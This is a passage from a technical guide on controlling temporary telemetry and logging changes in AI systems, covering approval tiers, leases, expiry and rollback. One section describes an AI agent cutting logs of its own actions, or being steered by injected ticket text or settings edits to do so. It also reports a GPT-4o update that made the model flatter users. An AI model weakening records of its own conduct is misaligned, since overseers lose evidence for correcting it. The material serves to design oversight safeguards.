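The conventions also provide for a hook, a function that an operator adds to send content to separate storage. The hook should run regardless of the opt-in settings and of whether the sampler keeps the trace. An operator could therefore have every opt-in setting off, keep 1% of traces, and still store the content of every conversation. An engineer filling in "data newly captured" should find out whether such a hook is running, because the content may already be in a store with proper access controls.

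Claude Code has similar defaults. It sends nothing to a customer's own telemetry system until someone configures the export, and even then it leaves most content out.

| Setting | Default record | What turning it on adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Length only | The text of prompts |
| Responses | Length only | The text of the model's responses |
| Tool details | For a failed call, an error category | The full error message, and the arguments and commands of tool calls |
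| Tool content | None | File contents, command output and web results from successful calls, on traces |
| Raw requests and responses | None | The whole conversation history, including system instructions and tool results, but never the model's extended thinking |

These defaults leave content capture off, so an engineer who wants it has to give a reason. But each setting may collect more than the engineer needs. For example, someone who turns on tool details to read one error message will also collect arguments from successful calls. The software shortens long arguments but records shell commands in full, which sometimes contain passwords. Anthropic advises turning the setting on only if the receiving system is approved to hold such content.

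In one documented case, turning on prompt capture also turns on response capture if nobody has set a value for responses. A request that names only the prompt setting could therefore understate what the company will capture, so the approver should ask for the values of both settings.

### When a court stops the deletion

The request for account 5820 promises deletion after seven days. A court can override such a promise, as OpenAI's users learned in 2025.

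The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other news organisations joined later. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of them, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users' wishes and many privacy laws required deletion. By May, it still had not told the court that it would preserve that data. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered the company, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

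OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order removed that protection for users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and for most developers using OpenAI's API. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were not affected. Developers with zero data retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve.

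OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the parties. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and would keep preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts. In October, OpenAI said it was storing the remaining data from April to September separately, and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

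The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. On 5 January 2026, the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld an order for OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI had wanted to hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). In March, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these as recently discovered. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

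In July, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They accused it of deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it could search them for the plaintiffs' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the company called the allegations "blatantly false". Wang asked both sides to propose a timetable for their written arguments, according to *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). In early November, the case was still awaiting summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

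The 2025 order concerned ordinary product logs, but a court could treat prompts that an engineer captured while debugging the same way. A court order could therefore override the retention period in a request. Before the travel company deletes captured arguments, its legal staff need to confirm that no such order covers them. An approver who is unsure whether a field is necessary should leave it out, because a court cannot make the company preserve data it never collected.

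### Why a client must not choose the log level

To keep a change within its scope, the software has to recognise which requests the change covers. A common shortcut is to check for a header, a labelled line of information that a client sends with its request. Dwyer describes a pattern from 2015 in which a request with the header `x-debug-enabled` gets the most detailed logging while every other request gets the normal level. This lets an engineer debug a single request without changing anything on the server.

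Anyone else who learns the header's name can do the same. Suppose a fully logged request produces 500 kilobytes of messages. A caller who sends 100 such requests a second adds 180 gigabytes an hour, while the travel company normally produces about 53 gigabytes a day. The company pays for the extra volume, which may also use up a daily data allowance shared with security records.

Dwyer considers disclosure the more serious problem. The header moves request contents, and sometimes access tokens, into the log store, where more people can read them. In an AI system, the logged messages could also include the developer's instructions to the model and any internal documents that a tool retrieved. An attacker who can read the logs but not the database could use the header to copy data from the database into the logs.

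The server should instead decide whose requests to log in detail, based on an identity it has already verified. For account 5820, it compares the account from the login with the rule in the toggle store and ignores any logging instructions the caller sends. If engineers need a header, the server can require a short-lived key that it issued, as one module for the Magento shopping software does. The gateway should remove unsigned debug headers from outside traffic, just as it discards a caller's sampling mark.

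### Four tiers of approval

Changes differ too much for one approval rule to suit them all. Four tiers cover the main cases:

| Tier | Typical changes | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved | Debug messages without customer content on one server for an hour; a diagnostic sampling rate within limits set by the service's owner | Nobody at the time; the toggle tool checks the limits |
| Peer approval | Tool arguments for one named customer; debug messages without customer content on many servers | Another engineer who knows the service and did not make the request |
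| Security approval | Anything that touches security signals or audit records, or suspends a safeguard classifier; content from many customers | The security team, together with privacy or legal staff where the change affects their duties |
| Break-glass | A change that cannot wait because harm is happening now | Nobody beforehand; a reviewer outside the incident afterwards |

If a change fits more than one of the first three tiers, the strictest applies. The request for account 5820 needs peer approval because it captures content from one customer and does not affect the other classes. Moreau should base that judgement on the test for hidden effects, not on the toggle's name.

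The security team's approval does not lift the ban on sampling audit records or switching them off.

In an emergency, an engineer can make a break-glass change by giving a one-line reason. The toggle tool records the reason, applies the change with a short expiry, and immediately alerts the security team and the service's owner. On the next working day, the reviewer decides whether the emergency was real and whether the company needs to do anything about data the change captured or lost. The engineer cannot use this route to stop audit recording either.

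NIST's security catalogue supports a pre-approved tier of changes but does not require one. Control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, review proposed changes of those types with explicit attention to security and privacy, and document its decisions. A pre-approved tier fits if the organisation reviews that type of change in advance and writes down the limits. CM-5 requires the organisation to enforce restrictions on who can make changes, so the toggle tool must block changes an engineer has no authority to make, rather than leaving enforcement to a policy document.

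For logging, AU-12(3) requires that chosen people or roles can change what a system logs, using criteria and within a time limit that the organisation sets. NIST suggests limits such as near real time, minutes or hours, and mentions extending logging temporarily to deal with a threat. Taking three days to approve more detailed logging during an attack would defeat the purpose of this control.

### Whether approval slows incident response

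Engineers object that approval slows them down when a change is urgent. If every booking is failing at three in the morning, waiting ten minutes for a signature adds ten minutes of failures. People may also avoid a slow process, for example by leaving detailed logging on permanently so that they never have to ask.

The tiers remove much of this delay. Most investigations start by getting more detail from a single server, which is pre-approved and takes effect at once. Recording one customer's arguments needs a colleague's approval, and a company with two engineers on call can get it in the time it takes to read the request.

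Security approval is harder at night. Suppose the engineer suspects that the safeguard classifier is slowing the service and wants to bypass it. If the security team takes 20 minutes to answer, customers wait 20 minutes longer for a possible fix. But ordinary request traces already include a timed span for each classifier check, so the engineer can often test the suspicion without a bypass. Requiring the engineer to explain why existing telemetry is not enough may therefore save more time than the approval takes.

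Acting quickly can also make an incident worse, as it did when Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from seven working servers. A second person might not have caught the mistake, but having to write down the removal's expected effect would at least have given staff a reason to ask what the flag did on a server without the new code.

The objection is stronger for a small team, because there may be no second engineer awake. The team can use break-glass changes at night and review them in the morning, which won't prevent a bad change but keeps engineers accountable. The emergency route could still become the normal one, so the toggle tool can track how often people use it and how long ordinary approvals take. If a third of all changes are emergencies, the limits on pre-approved changes are probably too tight or the approvers too slow, and the company should fix that instead of blaming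 its engineers.

### When an AI agent makes the request

Agents increasingly do the work of on-call engineers, including reading telemetry and proposing changes to it. An agent can fill in a request as well as a person can, and probably faster. But it should not approve a change to the records of its own actions, because a fault in the agent might then also remove the evidence of that fault.

An agent may try to reduce logging of its own actions without intending to hide anything. Suppose the travel company tells an agent to cut the storage bill by 30%, and the agent finds that records of its own tool calls take up the most space. Reducing those records is the quickest way to meet the goal. An attacker could also place text in a support ticket telling any agent that reads it to turn off a log. The approver should therefore see the old and new values directly from the toggle tool, because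 the agent's summary may repeat its own error or the attacker's claims.

NIST applies similar reasoning to people. Its control AU-9(4) lets only a subset of privileged users manage audit logging, because people who are subject to an audit could make its records less reliable. An agent with administrator access could do the same.

The rule is harder to enforce when the account on a request doesn't show who made it. In a session that a developer starts, Claude Code has no service account of its own, and its telemetry attributes commands and file edits to that developer. This helps with accountability, but a toggle tool given only the developer's account could not distinguish the developer's requests from the agent's. In Claude Tag, where people call on Claude from a shared Slack channel, the agent works under the organisation's shared identity, and Anthropic warns against using the user fields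 to identify who tagged it. An engineer could therefore ask the agent to file a request, then approve it from their own account, and the tool would record two different parties. The request should name both the agent's session and the person who gave the instruction, and the tool should bar both from approving it.

Settings files can also let an agent change telemetry without making a request. Claude Code ignores a project's shared settings when they would turn telemetry on, choose its destination or capture content. But the same file can turn off a type of telemetry unless an administrator's managed settings or the session's starting configuration fixes the value. An agent with permission to edit the file could therefore reduce what later sessions record, and the edit would look like an ordinary change to the project. Anthropic describes telemetry events as the source of audit data for Claude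 Code, so a company that uses them for audits should lock the values in managed settings.

Using a second agent as the approver would be quick and cheap. That agent may catch simple errors, such as a scope that covers every customer when the question concerns one. But if both agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistake or be misled by the same text. A person should decide on requests that affect the records of an agent's own actions.

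That rule could produce more requests than people can read carefully. If an agent proposed 300 changes a day, its approvers would soon start approving them without reading them. The company can let agents use the pre-approved tier for other services' diagnostic signals, because people set those limits in advance. It can also have the toggle tool refuse any change that would reduce an agent's own records. A person then needs to see only the requests for an exception, and an agent that files many of them is worth investigating.

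## Expiry: making a temporary change end

Lindqvist's request to record arguments for account 5820 gave an end time of 24 hours after approval, but writing that time on a form does not turn the setting off. Lindqvist may find the fault after two hours, go home and forget that the setting is still on. Expiry is the moment when a temporary change ends automatically unless someone renews it. Software teams also use the word for changes that stay in place until someone removes them.

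### Four forms of expiry

| Form | What happens at the deadline | The live setting if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The owner gets a message, or finds a task in the team's list | Stays changed |
| Time bomb | A build or test fails, or the program does not start | Stays changed |
| Lease | The setting returns to the baseline unless someone has renewed it | Returns to the baseline |
| Removal from the code | A programmer deletes the toggle and one of its two branches | Stays changed |

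Only the lease restores the live system without anyone having to act. A time bomb interrupts the developers but doesn't change the setting. With a time bomb on `record_arguments`, the travel company's next build would fail on Wednesday morning while the servers kept storing what customers had asked for. If the time bomb instead stops the program from starting, a server that restarts at night will stay down because of a forgotten debug setting.

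Removing a toggle can make a debug change permanent. When programmers delete a release toggle, they normally keep the new branch because the feature has been shown to work. Someone who deleted the `record_arguments` toggle in the same way while it was on would leave the recording code in place with no switch to turn it off.

### How long toggles last in practice

Researchers have measured how long feature toggles stay in the code of ordinary software. This differs from how long a debug setting stays on in an AI system, but the measurements show how well people remove things they meant to be temporary.

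Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, traced every toggle in the main toggle files of two open-source systems up to August 2025. The systems were Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, and GitLab, a platform where teams develop software. Both projects intend to remove their toggles, and Kubernetes programmers note a planned removal version beside some of theirs.

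| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Length of toggle history | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Toggles added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Toggles removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Active at the end | 155 | 403 |
| Median life | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active for longer than any removed toggle had lasted | 8 | 25 |

Developers added 35% more toggles than they removed in Kubernetes and 13% more in GitLab, so the number of toggles grew in both projects. One Kubernetes toggle had been in its first experimental stage since 2019. Tërnava calls such toggles de facto permanent.

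Tërnava also divides the median toggle lifetime in each project by the length of its release cycle, gets about six cycles for both, and concludes that release rhythm explains much of the difference. But the paper describes Kubernetes releases as roughly quarterly, which makes the 734-day Kubernetes median about eight cycles. It would be six only if a cycle lasted four months. Two projects are also a small basis for a general rule.

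In *On the Removal of Feature Toggles*, Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues (2021) studied 12 Python projects that each had at least ten toggles. They tracked "toggle components", the places where the code looks up a toggle or branches on it, and report that developers removed 75% of them within 49 weeks, with a median of 13 weeks. In the average project, however, only 65% of components were ever removed. These figures could both be right if developers removed a larger share of components in the projects that had the most, or if the 75% covers only components that were eventually removed.

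Hoyos and colleagues examined 103 toggles that had lasted more than 49 weeks and judged that developers had meant 64% of them to be long-term and 19% to be short-term. They found no clear evidence of intent for the rest. An architect on one project said that toggles should be short-term to fit a two-week delivery rhythm, yet more than half of the components lasted longer than 49 weeks. An engineer on another project said that the team removed toggles when it had time.

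The researchers also surveyed 61 practitioners, about 7% of those they reached. Of the respondents, 82% said they remove toggles, and 77% said they do so once the feature is stable in production. Only 16% mentioned scheduled audits. People who answer a survey about toggles may well be more careful with them than most.

Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams (2019), in *Software Development with Feature Toggles*, catalogued 17 practices from articles, talks and papers and asked practitioners which ones they used. Clean-up practices were the least used group. Of 20 respondents, nine created tasks for removing toggles, four used automatic reminders and one used time bombs. One practitioner called time bombs "very extreme" and advised against them, which is only one opinion but is consistent with their low use. The same practitioner had seen clean-up tasks postponed for six months, always at the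 top of the list for the next work period.

Better tools and clearer ownership help somewhat. The paper on software configuration by Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues cites research on open-source projects that found a named owner matters for shortening a toggle's life. It also describes a program at Uber that finds unused toggles and writes the code changes to delete them. Over 18 months, the program wrote changes for 1,381 toggles. Developers accepted 65% of the changes as written, and the rest needed more work or were not adopted.

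In telemetry, too, people add temporary things faster than they remove them, even in projects with rules about removal, and they neglect reminders in favor of other work. The numbers of weeks do not carry over, because the time limit in telemetry applies to a toggle's value. Engineers may be even less likely to remove debug changes. A release toggle has a natural end when the feature becomes stable, and most respondents remove theirs then. The equivalent point for a debug change is when the engineer finds the fault, but by then the engineer is focused on the repair.

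A forgotten debug or telemetry change does more harm than a forgotten release toggle, which mostly makes code harder to test and understand. A debug setting left on collects more private data every day, and a lowered sampling rate left in place loses more records.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

If engineers make λ temporary changes a week and each lasts *W* weeks on average, the number active at one time settles at

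*N* = λ × *W*.

If engineers add ten toggles a week and each lasts 20 weeks on average, about 200 are active at any time. A 24-hour lease limits the mean life to at most a seventh of a week, so on average no more than one or two would be active (10 × 1/7). Even if engineers renewed every lease twice, only about four would be active.

Active toggles build up gradually, which is one reason nobody notices the increase. If every active toggle has the same chance of removal each week, a company that starts with none has about 126 after 20 weeks and 185 after a year.

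The formula fits Tërnava's data reasonably well. Kubernetes added 5.85 toggles a month, and removed toggles had lasted 15.5 months on average, so the formula predicts 91 active toggles. The actual daily average was 103. For GitLab, it predicts 302, and the actual average was 394. Both predictions are too low, partly because the mean lifetimes exclude toggles that are still active, including the oldest.

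*W* is a mean, so a few forgotten changes can dominate the total. Suppose engineers end 95% of their changes after a day and forget the other 5% for a year. The median life is one day, but 26 of the 27 changes active at any time are forgotten ones. A lease helps mainly by ending the changes that engineers forget. With leases, an investigator who finds a record missing has one or two temporary changes to consider instead of dozens.

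### Time limits in real products

Several makers of business software build a time limit into their debug settings. Salesforce's *TraceFlag* describes a setting that records in detail what one user or one piece of code does. The setting's expiry date is required and must be less than 24 hours after the start. Oracle's *Activate and Deactivate Integrations*, which covers a service that passes data between business programs, states that debug tracing returns to the production level after 24 hours, whether it applies to one integration or all of them.

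SAP has a similar service. By default, its most detailed log level, which includes the content of messages, expires after ten minutes (*How to change the default expiry time for iFlow Log level 'Trace'*), and the less detailed debug level expires after 24 hours (*How to change the CPI iFlow Debug Log level default expiry time*). In another SAP product, a trace of incoming requests and responses stops after about three hours, and *How to Disable the 3 Hours Limit for OData API Trace* gives system load as the reason.

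| Maker | Setting | Time before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | Message trace with content | 10 minutes by default |
| SAP | Trace of requests and responses | About 3 hours |
| Microsoft | Troubleshooting mode, which unlocks protected antivirus settings | 4 hours, and at most 8 hours a day per device |
| Microsoft | Application logging to a web server's own file system | 12 hours |
| Salesforce | Trace flag for a user or piece of code | Under 24 hours |
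| Oracle | Debug tracing | 24 hours |

These products are not specific to AI, but they show that forced expiry is practical in software that many companies depend on. None of their makers lets the setting run for a week by default, and SAP's shortest limit applies to a level that records message content.

Ending the recording does not delete the data already collected, so that data needs its own expiry time. According to a comment published by SAP (2017), trace data disappears after its own retention period, typically an hour. Salesforce's *Debug Log* gives retention periods of 24 hours or seven days, depending on the kind of log. Salesforce also limits volume. If an organisation produces more than 1,000 megabytes of debug logs in 15 minutes, the system disables the trace flags and emails the people who last changed them. This limit can disable a setting that is much too broad long before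 it would expire.

Some users dislike forced expiry. On Oracle's customer forum, *Provide the ability to set tracing level to debug mode* asks for debug tracing that lasts a few days, because developers need it while they build and test. In *Debug Disappeared automatically from Production*, a user found that the setting had turned off automatically and that the message content of past runs was missing. The first request is reasonable, since a test system with invented customers can have a generous limit. The user in production needed a warning before the setting ended.

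### How a lease works

Suppose Moreau approves the request for account 5820 at 10:00 on Tuesday. A lease then works as follows:

1. The toggle tool checks the requested length against the maximum for this kind of change. It does not accept a lease without an end.
2. It stores the new value together with its scope, start time and end time, here 10:00 on Wednesday. The baseline stays as it was, and the lease lies on top of it.
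3. It sends the whole lease, including the end time, to every server in scope.
4. Each server checks the time whenever it needs the setting, and uses the baseline once the lease is over.
5. Half an hour before the end, the tool warns Lindqvist, who can renew the lease or let it run out.

In pseudocode, the check on each server is short:

```
# Runs each time the program needs the setting
if lease exists and lease.start <= now < lease.end:
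    value = lease.value
else:
    value = baseline.value
```

Each server turns the setting off at its expiry time without needing a command. If servers relied on a central service to send that command, any server that didn't receive it would keep recording indefinitely.

If a server's clock is an hour slow, the server would keep recording for an extra hour. To guard against this, it can also measure how long it has held the lease, using a timer unaffected by clock corrections, and stop at whichever limit comes first.

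The program should also check whether the debug setting has expired before recording anything. Oracle's *Activate an Integration* warns that the 24-hour reset may come late if an integration processes no messages, and tells users to switch debugging off themselves. An idle integration has nothing to record, but if a customer's message arrives on the third day and the program records it before checking the time, it captures a message outside the approved period.

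#### When a server loses contact

A server that loses contact with the configuration service still has the lease and its end time, so it keeps the temporary setting until Wednesday at 10:00 and then returns to the baseline. To do this, it needs its own copy of the baseline. If it restarts while cut off, it should start from the baseline.

A disconnected server cannot receive notice that someone has ended the lease early. If Lindqvist notices at noon on Tuesday that the setting captures passport numbers and cancels it, a disconnected server will keep capturing them for another 22 hours. The maximum length of a lease is therefore the longest time that a cancelled change can remain active.

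For riskier changes, the configuration service can grant the lease a few minutes at a time. It might give each server permission for the next five minutes and renew it every minute, so that a server that stops receiving renewals returns to the baseline within five minutes. The drawback is that if the configuration service fails, every such change ends on every server almost at once, during what is already an incident. This method suits changes that weaken a protection, such as a bypass of the safeguard classifier, better than ordinary debug logging.

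#### What to return to

Many tools store a setting's previous value and restore it after a temporary change. This fails when two changes overlap. Suppose the baseline log level is Information. At 10:00 one engineer sets it to Debug for two hours, and the tool stores Information. At 11:00 a colleague sets it to Trace for two hours, and the tool stores Debug. At noon the first timer restores Information, which ends the colleague's Trace logging an hour early. At 13:00 the second timer restores Debug, and the server stays at Debug with no expiry.

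Salesforce avoids the problem by allowing only one active trace flag for each user or piece of code. A lease layered on top of the baseline also avoids it, because it never stores an earlier value, and it picks up approved changes to the baseline. Similarly, if administrators change the company's policy while a device is in Microsoft's troubleshooting mode, the new policy takes effect when the mode ends.

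Resetting a temporary setting to the wrong value can do more damage than leaving it in place. SAP's *Log Level Automatically Sets to Incorrect value* describes systems where the debug level changed to Error after 24 hours instead of to Info. At the travel company, a log level of Error would discard the message that records an administrator giving account 4471 access to every booking. Automatic expiry therefore needs a check that the original value has been restored.

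#### Renewal, and a cap on it

To renew a lease, the owner should give a new reason, explaining what the change has revealed so far and what is still unknown. "Still investigating" is not enough to justify collecting customer data for a second day. The renewal needs the same approval as the original request, because the approver agreed to only 24 hours. The new period should start when the old one ends and have the same maximum length, so that nobody can line up a month of renewals at the start.

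Without a cap on renewals, a program can keep a temporary change active for years by renewing its lease every ten minutes, without anyone giving a reason. Int4, which makes testing tools for SAP systems, offers a scheduler to keep SAP's ten-minute trace active for longer. SAP's *CPI iFlow Trace Log Level Does Not Revert to Info* describes traces that end and then come back on systems that use helper plug-ins. A program is probably renewing them.

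A cap has to apply to the total time a setting is on within a given scope, no matter who requests it. Otherwise a colleague can file a new request as soon as the last renewal runs out. Microsoft's limit of eight hours a day, for example, applies to the device, and administrators cannot change it.

The travel company might allow two renewals, or three days in all. After that, the team has to let the change end or propose it as a new baseline, with the full review required for a permanent change. Red-teamers at an AI company may need a model without blocking for months, and repeated emergency extensions are a poor way to provide it. A weekly lease on Anthropic's internal-use exemption would have required about 48 renewals in eleven months. Some of those might have been careless, but under a cap, someone would have had to decide whether the exemption belonged in the permanent configuration and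 whom it should cover.

#### Rare faults

A short lease works badly for a rare fault. If a booking fails about once a week at random, a 24-hour lease has a 13% chance of capturing a failure, and three days have a 35% chance. Engineers would often use up their renewals without capturing one.

The harm comes from what the system captures, so a lease can be limited by the amount captured as well as by time. A lease that records only failed calls for one account could run for up to 14 days but end as soon as it has captured three failures. It would have an 86% chance of catching at least one failure and could never store the arguments of more than three calls. The tool should offer the longer period only for settings with a capture limit, so that people can't use it to get around the time cap.

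### When the end itself does harm

A setting may expire while an investigation still needs it. Suppose an on-call engineer turns on Debug messages on one server for an hour at 03:10 to investigate a fault. If the fault returns at 04:15, five minutes after the setting expires, the server won't have recorded the messages that would have explained it. The tool should therefore warn the engineer before expiry, in the channel where the incident team is working, and accept a one-line reason for another hour if the change is in the pre-approved tier. For a change that normally needs a second person, the break-glass route can cover one short renewal.

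A lease on a debug setting can give an incident as its reason and still have its own expiry time. Keeping the setting on until the incident closes would be simpler. But people leave incident tickets open for weeks, just as they do clean-up tasks, so temporary settings would again stay on too long.

A cut in sampling has the opposite problem, because ending it brings back the load that made it necessary. Suppose a fare sale raises traffic to 500 requests a second, with eight spans each. At the baseline sampling rate of 1, that is 4,000 spans a second, but the collector can handle only 3,000. An engineer lowers the rate for diagnostic signals to 0.25, which leaves 1,000 spans a second, and sets a four-hour lease. If the sale is still running when the lease ends, every server returns to the full rate at the same moment and the collector starts losing data.

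The tool can predict the volume at the full rate by dividing the current volume by the current rate, here 1,000 ÷ 0.25, or 4,000 spans a second. Since that is more than 3,000, the tool can raise the rate to 0.5, confirm that the collector can handle 2,000 spans a second, and hold the rate there while it alerts the owner. Raising the rate server by server over several minutes would make the increase more gradual but would not lower the final load.

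Holding the rate down is in effect a renewal that no person approved, so it should count towards the cap. Holding it down without approval is tolerable because the missing records are only diagnostic. If the load is still too high when the cap is reached, a person should choose between a larger collector and a lower baseline.

Other temporary changes add protection. During an attack on customer accounts, the security team might stop the assistant from changing bookings for accounts whose password was recently changed, or lower the classifier's blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. If the toggle tool forces a 24-hour lease on every change, these defences may expire on a Saturday while the attack continues, and an attacker who knows the rule can wait for that to happen.

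A temporary setting that protects the company should stay until someone removes it. A reminder is the weakest form of expiry for a debug setting, but it is right for a protective one, because ignoring it leaves the company protected for longer than necessary. While the setting is on, customers with new passwords will have to phone the company, and the stricter threshold will block some harmless requests. The security team should therefore get a review date and a count of the people affected, so that the inconvenience doesn't become permanent through neglect.

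### Which direction is safe

The expiry rule determines what happens to a temporary change that everyone forgets. The change may end automatically if the baseline protects people at least as well as the temporary setting does. If the temporary setting protects them better, only a person should end it. Protection here means working safeguards, complete security and audit records, and keeping private data out of logs.

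| Temporary change | At the deadline | If returning to the baseline causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Records more detail or customer content | Ends automatically | Renew with a fresh reason, up to the cap |
| Samples fewer diagnostic signals | Ends automatically, after a check on load | Hold at a reduced rate and alert the owner |
| Reduces security signals or suspends a safeguard classifier | Ends automatically, after a short lease | Return anyway, and cut diagnostic volume or turn away traffic |
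| Adds a block, a stricter threshold or extra security records | Stays, with a reminder to review it | A person decides when to end it |

Under the third row, if the classifier really was slowing the service, restoring it brings back the delay, and the company may have to send some customers to human staff until engineers repair the classifier. The security team can renew the bypass if it judges the risk acceptable, but the bypass should never renew without a request and leave a model running unchecked.

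Some changes reduce one risk and create another. During an attack, the security team may record the full text of suspicious conversations, which helps it trace the attacker but also stores what innocent customers wrote. Splitting the change in two resolves most of the conflict. The record of accounts, times and verdicts can stay on until a person ends it, while the recording of text runs on a lease of a day or two. If the software has only one toggle for both, it should stay on while the attack lasts, and a named member of the security team should have to confirm it every day. Restricting access to the stored text and keeping it only briefly would limit the harm.

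## Rollback: returning to a known state

A lease ends a temporary change at a time fixed in advance. If at noon a debug setting starts slowing every booking, the travel company cannot wait for the lease to expire at ten the next morning. It needs a rollback, which is a deliberate return to the baseline, followed by a check that the system has returned to it.

A rollback returns the system to a state that worked. In a forward fix, engineers instead leave the change in place and make another to repair its effects, which puts the system into a state it has never been in. Deleting old code does not repair anything by itself, and it can remove the state that engineers would want to return to.

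In April 2025, OpenAI used both a forward fix and a rollback after an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, late on Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. A toggle normally takes seconds to reverse, so for telemetry a rollback is usually faster than a forward fix, as well as safer.

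Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, classified how Microsoft's engineers ended serious incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI between June 2020 and February 2024. Rollbacks ended 15.2% of the incidents, and configuration rollbacks alone ended 6.3%. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but code changes ended only 7.6%, because engineers under time pressure preferred quicker remedies. Rollback only helps when a change caused the incident, so it can't fix a hardware fault such as a worn-out chip.

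### From a saved baseline to a checked return

Suppose the booking assistant's tool calls sometimes start several seconds late, and the team wants Debug messages from the agent software on all 40 of its servers. A change that the team can reverse goes through five steps:

1. Save the baseline. The toggle tool stores the current settings of every server, in a place that stays readable if those servers fail.
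2. Change a small scope, here two of the 40 servers.
3. Watch measures that the team stated beforehand, each with a limit.
4. Revert, either because a measure crossed its limit or because the team has its answer.
5. Verify, by comparing the actual state of every server with the baseline.

NIST control CM-2(3), reproduced by Open Security Architecture, calls for organisations to keep a chosen number of earlier baselines "to support rollback". Cloudflare requires each team to define, before a release, which metrics will show whether it has succeeded or failed and what to do if it fails. The travel company might revert if more than 1% of requests on the two servers fail, or if any completed booking change lacks an audit record. Ordinary health checks would not cover missing audit records.

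A small scope limits the damage but also makes it harder to see. Two servers out of 40 handle 5% of the traffic. If Debug messages make 4% of their requests fail, the company's overall error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be mistaken for normal variation. The team should therefore compare the two changed servers with the other 38. If all 40 servers together handle a million requests a day, the two would produce about 83 extra failures an hour, which would be easy to see in that comparison.

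Reverting can do damage too. OpenAI (2026) describes an incident on 4 March 2026 in which a circuit breaker, which stops an automatic process when something looks wrong, had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, other programs kept queuing adjustments based on information that was going out of date. When the pause ended, all the queued adjustments ran at once and took many model servers out of service. API users had errors and delays for about half an hour. Before ending a pause, engineers should discard any queued adjustments or check them against the current state.

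### Comparing the actual state with the baseline

For server *i* and setting *k*, let *A*ᵢ(*k*) be the value that the running program is using and *B*ᵢ(*k*) the baseline value. The differences are the set

*D* = {(*i*, *k*) : *A*ᵢ(*k*) ≠ *B*ᵢ(*k*)}.

After a rollback, *D* should contain only differences that a current lease explains. The comparison might give the travel company three lines:

| Server | Setting | Baseline | Actual | Meaning |
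|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Log level | Information | Debug | The server was restarting and missed the command; revert it again |
| 12 | `record_arguments` | Off | On for account 5820 | A lease covers this; leave it |
| 31 | Retention of debug messages | 7 days | 30 days | No lease or approval exists; find out who changed it |

The values in *A* have to come from the running programs, because the toggle store shows only what each server should be using, and server 7 would look correct there. A test request provides another check, since a server that reports the level Information should produce no Debug messages when it handles one. The comparison also has to cover every server. At Knight Capital, one server out of eight was enough to cause the loss, and if one server out of 40 is wrong, checking five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it.

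The baseline may have changed since the team saved it. If the security team added a new login record on Wednesday, restoring all of Tuesday's configuration would delete that record. A rollback should restore only the settings that the temporary change touched, to their currently approved values.

A comparison made immediately after the rollback may be correct but insufficient, because an automated deployment can reapply the bad value. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 25 July 2026, an update with incompatible routing settings stopped an internal service from fetching user data, and logins failed in ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex. Engineers rolled the update back by 2:50 am and tried to block it from returning, but a bug in the deployment system prevented the block from working, and an automated deployment applied the same settings again. The second disruption began at about 4:24 am.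 Any check made in the intervening 94 minutes would have passed. The team must therefore remove the bad value from the source that automation deploys from, and should repeat the comparison after the next automated run.

Engineers can also roll back too narrowly. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an August 2025 notice in which Anthropic said it had reversed a faulty upgrade for Claude Opus 4.1 and then discovered that Opus 4 was also affected. The check therefore has to include everything that received the change, not just the model or server where somebody noticed the fault.

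### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

All five steps assume that engineers can still reach the system. In December 2024, a telemetry change cut off that access at OpenAI, and all its services failed or ran badly for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes the incident in unusual detail.

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of servers managed by Kubernetes. Each cluster has a data plane, which answers users' requests, and a control plane, which administers the cluster. Engineers give instructions to the control plane through its API servers. The data plane is meant to keep running if the control plane fails, but at OpenAI it depended on the control plane for DNS, the system that services used to look up each other's network addresses by name.

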